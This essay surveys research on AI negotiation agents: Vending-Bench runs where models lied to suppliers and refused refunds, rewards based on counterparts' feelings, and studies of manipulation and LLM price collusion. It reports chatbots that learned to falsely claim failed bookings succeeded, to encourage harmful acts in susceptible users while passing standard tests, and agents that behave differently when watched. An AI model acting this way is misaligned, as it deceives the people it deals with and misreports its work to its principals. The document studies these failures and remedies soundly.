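Andon Labs, an AI testing company, has models run a simulated business, which shows how they treat suppliers when they have a long future to consider. The first version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), tested whether models could stay coherent over long periods. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and a vending machine. For a simulated year, it finds suppliers online, haggles by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end. This is an instruction rather than a training reward, so the test shows how existing models pursue a year-long goal but not what they would learn from being trained on one.

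Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. All three models lied to suppliers. On day 6 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the false price. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old supplier's price list.

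| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, paid almost no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices accurately |

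The most profitable model was honest, so success didn't require lying, but honesty didn't guarantee success either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of its predecessors' deceptive behaviour and earned less. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the lying returned in Claude Fable 5. All these models had the same goal, so the length of the horizon can't explain why some lied and others didn't. The difference more likely comes from how their developers trained them.

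Customers and rivals fared no better than suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs of a version where several models run machines at the same location. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the third model, Kimi K3, broke one. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't a reliable partner either. It proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

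The formula for V may explain why a year of deals didn't make these models honest. A lie reduces future business only if it makes the supplier less likely to return, and a supplier who can't check a rival's price has no reason to leave. A model that can search for another supplier online also has a W close to V. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty. The known end date can't explain lies on days 6 and 200, though it might have encouraged some other misconduct.

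A long horizon can even make a harmful relationship attractive. Fable 5 planned to become a competitor's wholesaler and described "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In the formula, p rises just as much when a partner is too dependent to leave as when it wants to stay.

Models may also behave differently when they know that the other parties are simulated. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from its paper. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were staged. It also haggled weakly and finished twelfth. A model with such suspicions might deceive a simulated supplier but treat a real one honestly, or it might behave well because it expects someone to be checking.

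The test would reveal more if the simulated suppliers could compare the quotes they receive and stop serving a buyer they catch lying. If a model then lied less, it would be responding to the value of future deals, and its honesty would probably last only where suppliers can check.

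## Can an agent be trained on scores for how the other side feels?

A reward that counts later deals is incomplete until those deals happen or someone forecasts them. A trainer can instead score the counterpart's experience as soon as a negotiation ends, and reward the agent for both results:

reward = own gain + weight × counterpart's score

The score could be the counterpart's answers to the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI) or an estimate of them. This differs from rewarding an agent for both sides' points, because the points people earn are a poor predictor of how they feel.

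### Choosing the weight

The weight is the amount the principal would give up on this deal to raise the score by one point. In the earlier goodwill calculation, a point was worth about 7 to a buyer with no other supplier, and less than 1 if a replacement cost 48. The table applies weights of 1 and 7 to the delivery example, with invented supplier scores on the SVI's seven-point scale.

| Agreed terms | Buyer's gain | Supplier's score | Reward, weight 1 | Reward, weight 7 |
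|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price 130 | 70 | 3.5 | 73.5 | 94.5 |
| Price 145 | 55 | 5.0 | 60 | 90 |
| Price 137, early payment | 59 | 5.5 | 64.5 | 97.5 |

The agent's best option is to push the price down to 130 when the weight is 1, and to trade early payment for a lower price when the weight is 7. Simply paying 145 is the worst option at both weights, because it costs the buyer 15 and raises the supplier's score by only 1.5. A moderate weight can therefore teach an agent to look for trades without making it generous on price. A weight of 50 would make it pay 160 if that raised the supplier's score to 6.

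For most one-off purchases, the weight on the other side's feelings should be close to zero, unless the principal wants to be kind for its own sake. An agent that handles both one-off and repeated purchases needs to know which it is negotiating. A trainer could vary the weight between practice negotiations and state it in the agent's instructions each time. The agent could then learn to adjust, as the bosses in Hart and Schweitzer's study did when their payoffs depended on an employee's effort.

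### Asking, predicting or judging

The most direct score is the counterpart's own rating of the negotiation. *CaSiNo* (2021) collected 1,030 text negotiations in which 846 people, playing neighbours at a campsite, divided packages of food, water and firewood. Afterwards, they rated how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent, both on five-point scales. Some were satisfied despite scoring few points because they thought the other person had good reasons for claiming the items.

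Training needs far more ratings than this. Liu and colleagues' buyer went through about 30,000 practice negotiations. Few firms could pay people to take part in that many, but an AI counterpart can rate every one. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) adds a satisfaction measure to simulated price negotiations, meant to capture things like whether a party's demands were met and whether it would deal with the other side again.

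In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents' ratings of each other carry over into their next game. The agents either give feedback that a statistical formula turns into a trust score, rate five set behaviours, or choose their own criteria. As the title suggests, agents may judge correctly whom to trust but make little use of that judgment when deciding what to accept. A high rating from an AI counterpart may therefore have little effect on the next deal, and the MIT tournament showed that such ratings only partly match people's.

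A trainer can also train a model to predict people's ratings from the CaSiNo transcripts, then use it to score negotiations that nobody has rated. *Towards Emotion-Aware Agents For Negotiation Dialogues* (2021) analyses the CaSiNo ratings of satisfaction and liking. However, the data set is small for training a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to build their predictor of persuasion.

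An earlier experiment gives some idea of what such a model could learn. In *Subjective Perceptions in Wartime Negotiation*, Wang, Pynadath and Marsella (2013) had 240 people each play four games against a program. The two sides divided a territory by exchanging offers or by fighting, and the people then answered questions adapted from the SVI. The table shows how their answers correlated with the record of the game.

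| Record of the game | Feelings about outcome | Feelings about process | Feelings about relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory at the end | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Territory at the end, compared with first demand | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Rounds needed to reach agreement | −0.43 | −0.55 | −0.54 |

Reaching an agreement mattered a great deal to how people rated the relationship. Those who won all the territory in battle rated it lower than those who ended with a below-average share, which they nearly always got by agreement.

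The strongest correlation in the table accounts for only about 30% of the variation in one score. An accurate predictor can also be a bad reward to train on. Slow bargaining may annoy people, or it may just mean the two sides had little room to agree. If the predictor relies on speed, the agent will learn to give way early in both cases.

In most recent work, a language model scores the conversation. This is inexpensive and works for any kind of conversation, but the agent then learns the model's standard for a good relationship.

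### How Sotopia-RL trains an agent

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained on scores for how the other side feels. Its practice tasks come from a role-playing environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *SOTOPIA*. Two language models play characters with private goals, in situations that include negotiation, persuasion and collaboration. In one situation, two friends are camping on a cold night with only one blanket, which one friend wants to keep and the other wants to share.

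GPT-4o scores each character on seven scales after the conversation, and Yu and colleagues used three of them for training. The goal score, from 0 to 10, measures how far the character got what it wanted. The relationship score, from −5 to 5, measures whether the conversation helped or harmed the character's ties and reputation. The knowledge score, from 0 to 10, measures whether the character learned anything new and important. The researchers added the relationship and knowledge scores mainly to help the agent reach its goal, not to protect the other side.

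A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which lines helped. GPT-4o therefore rereads the finished conversation and rates how much each of the agent's lines contributed to each score, as a fraction between 0 and 1:

credit for a line = score for the conversation × contribution of the line

If the conversation scored 9 on the goal and a line's contribution was two thirds, the line earns a credit of 6. Yu and colleagues rescale each line's credits for goal, relationship and knowledge to run from 0 to 1, then average them to get its reward. A line with credits of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 would get a reward of 0.6.

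They trained the agent in four steps:

1. GPT-4o played both characters in 100 scenarios, and then rated its own lines as described above.
2. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to imitate these conversations.
3. Another copy of Qwen2.5-7B became the reward model. It learned to predict a line's reward from the conversation up to that point, without seeing what came next.
4. The agent wrote 16 versions of its next line, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made the better ones more likely.

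The last step improves one line of dialogue at a time, so the agent can plan ahead only as well as the reward model can predict how a line will affect the rest of the conversation. The trained agent still learned to combine aims. Playing the friend without the blanket, it acknowledged how good the blanket felt, offered to stay close to the fire and then proposed sharing.

### Did the relationship score help?

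Yu and colleagues tested their agents on 14 difficult scenarios, with the imitation-trained model as partner and GPT-4o as judge. The table includes the judge's score for financial benefit, which ranges from −5 to 5. None of these agents trained on that score.

| Scores in the reward | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Financial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 | 0.56 |
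| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 | 0.91 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 | 0.59 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 | 0.75 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 | 1.16 |

An agent trained only to improve the relationship did as well at reaching its goal as one trained only on the goal, but it gained less financially. Training on all three scores produced the best results on both the goal and finances. In these scenarios, attending to the relationship didn't keep the agent from achieving its own aims.

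Yu and colleagues never trained an agent on just the goal and knowledge scores, which would have tested the effect of removing only the relationship score. The closest comparison is the agent trained on the goal score alone, which scored 0.60 lower on the goal and 0.92 lower on the relationship than the agent trained on all three scores. Some of that difference could come from removing the knowledge score.

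People saw much less improvement than GPT-4o did. Four annotators rated goal completion in 28 conversations per method, and gave the full method 5.89 and the goal-only agent 5.80. Yu and colleagues argue that their agent isn't just exploiting one judge, because the gain held up with five different AI judges. That is reassuring about the choice of AI judge, but a difference of 0.09 in so few conversations is weak evidence that people would notice the benefit. The annotators didn't score the relationship in this comparison, so the only evidence that it improved comes from AI judges. The choice of partner also matters. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the goal score was 6.71 for the full method and 6.61 for the goal-only agent.

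When Yu and colleagues doubled any one of the three weights, including the one on the relationship, the goal score fell to between 7.05 and 7.41 and the relationship score to between 2.43 and 3.06. Raising the weight on the relationship should improve the relationship score, or at least not lower it, so chance differences between training runs may be as large as the effect of the weights. A firm that calculated a weight of 7 would still have to test how its agent behaved.

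The agent also became worse at keeping secrets, which its reward didn't cover. Its secrecy score across all 90 scenarios was −0.61, compared with −0.06 for the goal-only agent (0 means the agent revealed nothing). If a buyer's agent built rapport by revealing its budget, the buyer would end up paying more.

### Successors in 2026

*SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes how each line earns credit. The method removes different combinations of the agent's lines from a conversation, has two models continue it, and scores the results. Each line's credit is based on how much including it improves the score, on average. On the difficult scenarios with GPT-4o as partner, the paper reports a goal score of 7.18, compared with 6.68 for Sotopia-RL. But Yu and colleagues had reported 7.17 for Sotopia-RL in the same setting, so it is unclear whether the new method is better.

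*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on whole conversations and changes how much each quality counts as the conversation unfolds. After each of the agent's lines, a judge model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including progress towards the goal and sensitivity to the relationship. The score for a quality is the share of its criteria that the line meets. The weights favour rapport early on, the goal in the middle, and a balance of the two near the end. Averaged over four partner models, the agent achieved 52.3% of its goals and scored 35.8 on the relationship measure, compared with 48.6% and 26.0 for a Sotopia-RL agent built on the same model. An agent trained only by imitation scored 29.2 on relationships, so in this test the Sotopia-RL agent reached more of its goals than the imitation agent but had worse relationships.

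*One Model, All Roles* (2026) has one model play both characters and rewards each at the end with a combination of all seven SOTOPIA scores. According to a Microsoft Research summary, the model learned empathy and compromise, but reward gaming was a practical problem.

All of these are general social agents, for which negotiation is one task among many. Recent projects that train dedicated negotiators still tend to leave the relationship out. Tabacof and Joglekar, for example, deliberately use no model to judge the conversation during training. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) takes the same approach to social agents more broadly, rewarding an agent only for results that a program can check, such as whether the two sides' final plan is correct. It keeps SOTOPIA's ratings as an additional measure.

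### Rating after the consequences are known

Yu and colleagues' most useful finding may be that training works better when the judge rates each line after the conversation is over. The trained agent's goal score was 7.81 when GPT-4o rated the lines this way, but 6.69, no better than imitation, when it rated each line without seeing the rest of the conversation. Some consequences, however, appear only after the conversation has ended. For example, a supplier may be delighted when a buyer promises larger orders, but much less happy next quarter when the orders don't arrive.

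*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with shopping chatbots. A customer who rates a chatbot right after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and that guess depends on what the chatbot said. False good news raises the rating, so training on immediate ratings rewards the chatbot for giving it.

Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the rater an outcome before asking for a rating. In the main task, a shop has three products with hidden features, and the customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. A language model plays the customer, questions the chatbot and chooses a product or leaves. The simulation then reveals whether the purchase has the required feature. After seeing this, the simulated customer says which of two shops' chatbots it preferred, and the chatbot trains on 10,000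 such comparisons. The chatbot can still talk the customer into a bad purchase, but it can't change what the customer learns before rating it.

Liang and colleagues measured the true value of a purchase separately from the ratings. They scored buying nothing as 0, buying an unsuitable product as −1, and buying a suitable product as the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. In one simulation, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings received ratings of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the true value of its customers' purchases averaged −0.71. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight ratings instead, the rating was 0.41 and the true value 0.18.

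They then tested two chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before | Rating after | True value | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The misleading chatbot and the more honest one received almost the same ratings before the outcome, so a questionnaire at that point couldn't have distinguished them. This is a serious problem for any reward based on how a supplier feels at signing.

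Hindsight helps only with what the rater eventually learns. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 without mentioning a suitable one for $770. In training, the simulated customers learned only about the product they had bought, so nothing discouraged the omission. Revealing every product's features to them would discourage it.

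A trainer of negotiators faces the same choice. If the simulated supplier never learns the buyer's budget, a buyer who falsely says "I can go no higher" still earns a good rating. Revealing the budget would penalise the bluff, but the rating would then come from a supplier who knows more than real suppliers usually do. Revealing it suits a principal who wants an honest agent. A principal who wants only an accurate forecast of repeat business should reveal what real suppliers find out, such as late payments and missing orders.

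Negotiation is also harder to simulate than shopping. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but it has to forecast whether a supplier's costs will rise or its staff will hold a grudge. The forecast may not have to be very accurate when the question is simple, since Liang and colleagues found that a much smaller simulator still gave a positive true value, 0.12 compared with 0.18 for the larger one.

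### Weights and limits

Under a weighted reward, a large enough gain in one term can make up for any loss in the other, and some principals will want to rule out certain trade-offs. In the war game, people rated the relationship 4.42 when they reached an agreement and 2.26 when they didn't. With a weight of 7, that difference adds about 15 to the reward, so an agent might agree to pay 210 for a delivery it could get elsewhere for 200, to avoid the lower rating that comes with a failed negotiation.

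A fixed limit prevents this. Liu and colleagues penalised a buyer that went over its budget, and *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* does the same to a seller that goes below cost. Bergemann and colleagues suggest training an agent in stages, first to respect its limit and then to seek more surplus. Price limits are easy to check, and software outside the model can also block forbidden deals when the agent is in use.

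A ban on false statements is harder to enforce because the lies have to be detected. During training, a program or judge can compare the agent's claims with its instructions, which contain its real budget and any rival quotes. Imperfect checking may be enough. If a bluff lowers the price from 145 to 130, it raises the reward in Liu and colleagues' formula from 0.55 to 0.70. If a detected lie scores −1 instead, bluffing has a lower expected reward than honesty once the checker catches more than about 9% of lies. A penalty in training is in effect a very large weight in the reward, so an agent may still lie where it has learned that checks are rare.

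A ban on lying protects strangers as well as regular suppliers, but an agent can obey it and still be rude, ignore what the supplier needs or miss a trade. A weighted score can reward the agent for avoiding these failures, if the score is sound.

A limit can also be too strict for a long relationship. A buyer might sensibly pay 205 for one delivery, 5 more than its best alternative (BATNA) would cost, to help a valuable supplier through a bad quarter. A limit based on that one deal would prevent this. The principal could approve such exceptions or set the limit on the total from several deals, which again requires forecasting the later ones.

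## What goes wrong when good relations are rewarded?

An agent rewarded when a supplier thinks well of it can earn that reward by treating the supplier well, but also by deceiving the supplier or giving away its principal's money. If it treats a competitor as a partner, the two may prosper at their customers' expense.

### Pleasing a supplier without treating it better

There is nothing wrong with a supplier enjoying a negotiation because the buyer's agent was polite and listened, even though the price was no better. It is a problem if the supplier is pleased because it believes something false, for example that larger orders are coming or that the buyer will return a favour in full. People who traded favours with Equalist gave back more than they had received, but liked Equalist no less. One way to tell courtesy from manipulation is to ask whether the supplier would still be pleased if it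 learned the facts.

An agent rewarded for both low prices and high ratings from suppliers still has a reason to try flattery before offering early payment. Paying early raises the rating but costs the buyer money, while an insincere compliment can raise it for free.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot learns when it is trained only to earn good ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising. They used about 128,000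 opening situations of four kinds.

| Conversation | What pleased the user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a trip, when the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Hearing nothing about the error | To say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Therapy-style talk with someone drawn to a harmful act | Support for the wish | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
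| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Trying it and enjoying it at first | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking task is the closest to a negotiation because, in both, the other party can't see everything the agent does. If a buyer's agent says it has recommended a supplier to head office, for example, the supplier can't check.

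In a second experiment with the therapy-style conversations, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while other users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

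A procurement agent that keeps notes on every supplier has similar clues. It might learn that a new sales representative responds to praise, while an experienced one wants early payment. Average ratings would hide this tailored behavior, and a small audit could easily miss it. If an agent manipulates people in 2% of its conversations, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no examples. Standard tests are no more reliable. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, and the chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

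Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, which worked only in part. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce harm in therapy-style conversations. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to steer people away from travelling. Similarly, a negotiator banned from making false statements might hint at larger orders instead of promising them.

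Having people rate the agent after they know the outcome worked well for the shopping chatbots, and it would catch the false booking because the traveller ends up without a ticket. It wouldn't catch the steering, because someone who stays at home never learns that the agent failed to book. To detect that, a reviewer needs to see what information the agent had and what it did. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person. A firm could therefore have independent reviewers score some of its agent's negotiations, though they can't report how the supplier felt.

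Disclosure is a weaker defence. A buyer could tell suppliers that its agent is rewarded for pleasing them, but "Sponsored" labels hardly changed what people bought from the persuasive chatbot.

All of this evidence comes from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the users' behaviour was unrealistic. Manipulation also appeared when they trained other models, with up to 27 billion parameters. They did not reward any of the models for a result such as a good price, so the experiment can't show how often a negotiator would choose manipulation over an honest trade.

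### Feigned emotions

Human negotiators also fake feelings, and the best evidence on whether this helps them concerns anger. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (Campagna et al., 2016) reports four studies of feigned anger. Faking anger brought little benefit during the negotiation and did lasting damage afterwards, an effect the paper calls blowback.

Faking anger also harms the negotiator who does it. In five studies reported in *Motivated by guilt and low felt trust*, Campagna, Mislin and Bottom found that people who used anger as a tactic felt guiltier afterwards and thought the other side trusted them less. *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* reports three more studies in which faking anger also lowered negotiators' own subjective value, and guilt accounted for the effect.

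These results are encouraging for honest negotiators but may not restrain an AI agent. An agent trained for goodwill is more likely to fake warmth than anger, and people rarely resent a compliment unless they find out it was false. Guilt may also make a person hesitate to repeat a trick, but a goodwill reward doesn't produce guilt. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that agents currently enter a market with no reputation to lose. A firm could change this by having its agent negotiate under one lasting identity, a condition for restraint in Xie's model, so that suppliers who catch it pretending can remember it.

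### Buying goodwill with the principal's money

Many language models concede too readily even without a reward for goodwill. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang et al., 2026) found that leading models often abandoned a contested position after limited resistance. It attributes this to training that makes assistants agreeable and eager for consensus. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, where agents schedule meetings and haggle in a marketplace, leading models usually completed the task but frequently accepted poor deals. Telling them to act in the user's best interest helped but did not solve the problem.

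Being agreeable can cost a negotiator money. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents negotiated refunds while playing people with different personalities. Highly agreeable agents had given up over 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones had given up less than 10% for most of the conversation. The agreeable agents reached a resolution more often, so some of their concessions helped them reach agreements.

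Knowing what the other side wants can make the problem worse. The car sellers' agents used that knowledge to satisfy buyers without getting enough in return. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in car negotiations: agents had to name something to ask for before each concession. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. Requiring a matching request for every concession is therefore weak protection for the principal.

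Counting concessions is also a poor way to measure generosity. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) describes a GPT-5.4 seller that came down politely from 55 to 34.9 and finally accepted 29.72. The benchmark scores this as about 0% of the surplus for the seller. But the seller's minimum was 17.8 and the buyer's maximum was 29.7, so by those figures the seller got the whole surplus. A Gemma 4 seller in the same benchmark conceded only once, from 75 to 68, and got 84%. To find out whether a goodwill reward has made an agent too generous, a trainer should compare its final terms with those of the same agent trained without that reward.

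Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows over-generosity in a real shop. A Claude agent called Claudius sold snacks and other goods to the company's employees, who talked it into discounts and into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In the second phase, Anthropic added another agent as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

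The manager ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic thinks fixed procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting a customer, helped more than the manager did. Anthropic also changed several other things at the same time, including the model, so it's unclear from the shop's later profits how much each change contributed.

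A budget for concessions can protect the principal if the trainer has overvalued goodwill. Suppose the reward values a point of goodwill at 7 when it is really worth 1. The agent will concede up to 7 for each point, wasting up to 6. A limit of 3 per delivery would cap the loss. Project Vend suggests that the limit has to cover refunds, credits and free extras as well as the price, or the agent can be generous in any form the limit leaves out. No experiment described above tests such a budget directly. The nearest evidence is that with Liu and colleagues' penalty, their buyer almost never exceeded its price limit.

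Training on the principal's result can also correct an untrained model's softness. Hua and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on six kinds of task. After training, the buyer opened below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3%. Across the six tasks, the trained versions scored an average of 0.619 for their principals, compared with 0.389 before training and 0.613 for the much larger GPT-5.2. But training in one setting can worsen performance in another. When the model was trained only on scheduling meetings, its score for haggling over second-hand goods fell from 0.318 to 0.167. A firm that trains an agent on long supplier relationships should therefore also test it on one-off purchases.

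### What loyalty requires

A loyal agent needs to know how much its principal wants to give up for goodwill, and what it may do to the other side. Lawyers face a version of this problem, and in October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how they represent clients in negotiations. The report, summarised in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), relies on people familiar with the discussions. It says Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers press their client's case while accepting that the result should be reasonable. Anthropic has considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and rules. It is also weighing how often an agent should check in with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents. Anthropic declined to comment, so these are reported ideas, not settled policy.

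The rules for human agents are another possible model. According to Colliander, Anthropic's report on Project Swap notes that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The report suggests that AI agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they understand their client.

A duty to get the best price works when an agent is selling shares to a stranger. In the delivery example, the same duty, taken literally, would forbid the agent to pay 145 when it could get 130, even if the principal wanted to keep the supplier. The signed document could solve this by setting a budget for concessions and listing the suppliers it covers. The agent would then be loyal in spending that money, because the principal had chosen to pay for goodwill.

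An agent that considers others may do nearly as well for its principal when there are many good trades to find. In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each book market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Colliander reports that agents with ruthless instructions did only 0.02 better, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents that also tried to find everyone a book they liked. Upgrading from the cheapest model to a stronger one made six times as much difference. People value the same book differently, so one person's gain needn't be another's loss. Haggling over price alone would create a sharper conflict.

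More frequent check-ins could have the side effect of making agents less honest. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), agents conceded in smaller steps in six of seven games when the user was present, making 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 when the user was absent. They also presented the user's preferences as firmer than they were in 17.35% of negotiations, up from 2.92%. This tactic hardly helped, as its correlation with results was only 0.08. A checker could compare the agent's claims with a written record of what the principal really wants.

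A firm can be satisfied with a poor deal, so it should also check the results. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices but considered their deals just as fair as people with the stronger model considered theirs. A firm should compare what its agent paid with what others paid for similar goods, and check whether the supplier delivered on time and did business with it again.

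### When cooperation becomes a cartel

Two sellers that compete for the same customers can also build a good relationship, which lets them charge those customers more. Economists study this with a simulated market in which sellers set prices repeatedly. The table uses the standard demand formula from these experiments for two sellers with costs of 1 per unit. The competitive price is 1.47; when both sellers charge it, neither can gain by changing its price alone. Their combined profit is highest when both charge the monopoly price of 1.93.

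| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 | 94 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 73 |
| A cuts to 1.65, B stays at 1.93 | 41.2 | 19.5 | 84 |

If both charge 1.93, A can gain about 7 by cutting its price once. But if B responds by charging the competitive price from then on, A loses about 11 in every later period. A seller that values the next period at least 39% as much as this one therefore does better by keeping its price high. The supplier in the earlier example had the same kind of reason to keep its promise of spare capacity. A reward that covers future profits strengthens both reliable supply and collusion, without distinguishing between them.

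Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple algorithms can learn by trial and error to keep prices above the competitive level, without exchanging messages. These algorithms often took a long time to train, which made them less likely to cause trouble in practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) therefore repeated the test with language models, which need no special training.

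Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, describes the design used by Fish and colleagues. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each received both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. Fish and colleagues told the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not instruct them to collude or coordinate. They ran 21 markets with instructions that stressed protecting profitability, and another 21 with instructions that mentioned the extra sales a lower price can bring. Prices rose above the competitive level with both sets of instructions. They were higher with the first set, and sometimes exceeded even the monopoly price.

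In their notes, the agents often expressed concern about starting a price war. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset some markets to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more than it had originally. So an agent that values peace with its competitor will raise prices without any explicit agreement.

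Later experiments found other forms of collusion. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents selling several products divided the market between them. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game and gave them a private channel. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round, after one warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Banning private messages is therefore not enough to prevent collusion, and a law that requires proof of an agreement may not catch tacit collusion. Anthropic also found that agents in similar situations tend to make the same choices, so competitors that all use the same model could move towards the same price.

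Garra repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found weaker collusion. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of markets with the first instructions and 29% with the second. He then tested three remedies. A warning in the instructions reduced the excess but didn't eliminate it. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level with the first instructions. Adding another active seller had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with that many sellers. These are early results from one inexpensive model, but they suggest that changing what agents earn works better than warning them.

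A trainer could include the damages in the reward:

expected damages = chance of detection × damages multiple × overcharge per unit × units sold

In the table, each seller that charges 1.93 overcharges by about 0.45 per unit on about 36 units, or 16.5 in total. If damages are three times the overcharge, the monopoly price stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds about 23%, though a smaller overcharge might still pay. A fixed fine would be less useful because, in the theoretical model behind Garra's test, fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel eventually settles on.

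The simplest precaution is to leave competitors out of any reward for good relations. A sales agent could be rewarded when a customer returns, but not for gaining a rival's goodwill. The agent could still match rivals' prices without communicating with them, so someone has to compare its prices with costs and with prices in more competitive markets.

### Favouring a familiar supplier

The same bias can affect a buyer's choice between suppliers. Suppose an agent gives each point of a supplier's rating a weight of 7, and a newcomer is rated one point below the current supplier because the two sides don't know each other yet. The newcomer then has to charge 7 less per delivery for its offer to score as well overall. This may be a fair price for reliability if the higher rating predicts more reliable deliveries, but if it reflects only pleasant conversations, the buyer overpays and the newcomer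 loses an order it deserved. The reward doesn't account for the newcomer's loss, because only the chosen supplier fills in the questionnaire.

A buyer can reduce this risk by regularly inviting new bids and having someone compare them without knowing who made them. It can also record how much extra it pays a familiar supplier and check later whether that supplier delivered better than others. The strong effect of a new seller in Garra's experiment gives some indirect support for keeping the market open, though he studied collusion among sellers rather than a buyer's loyalty. A public body may owe every bidder equal treatment, in which case its agent should give goodwill no weight when choosing a supplier.
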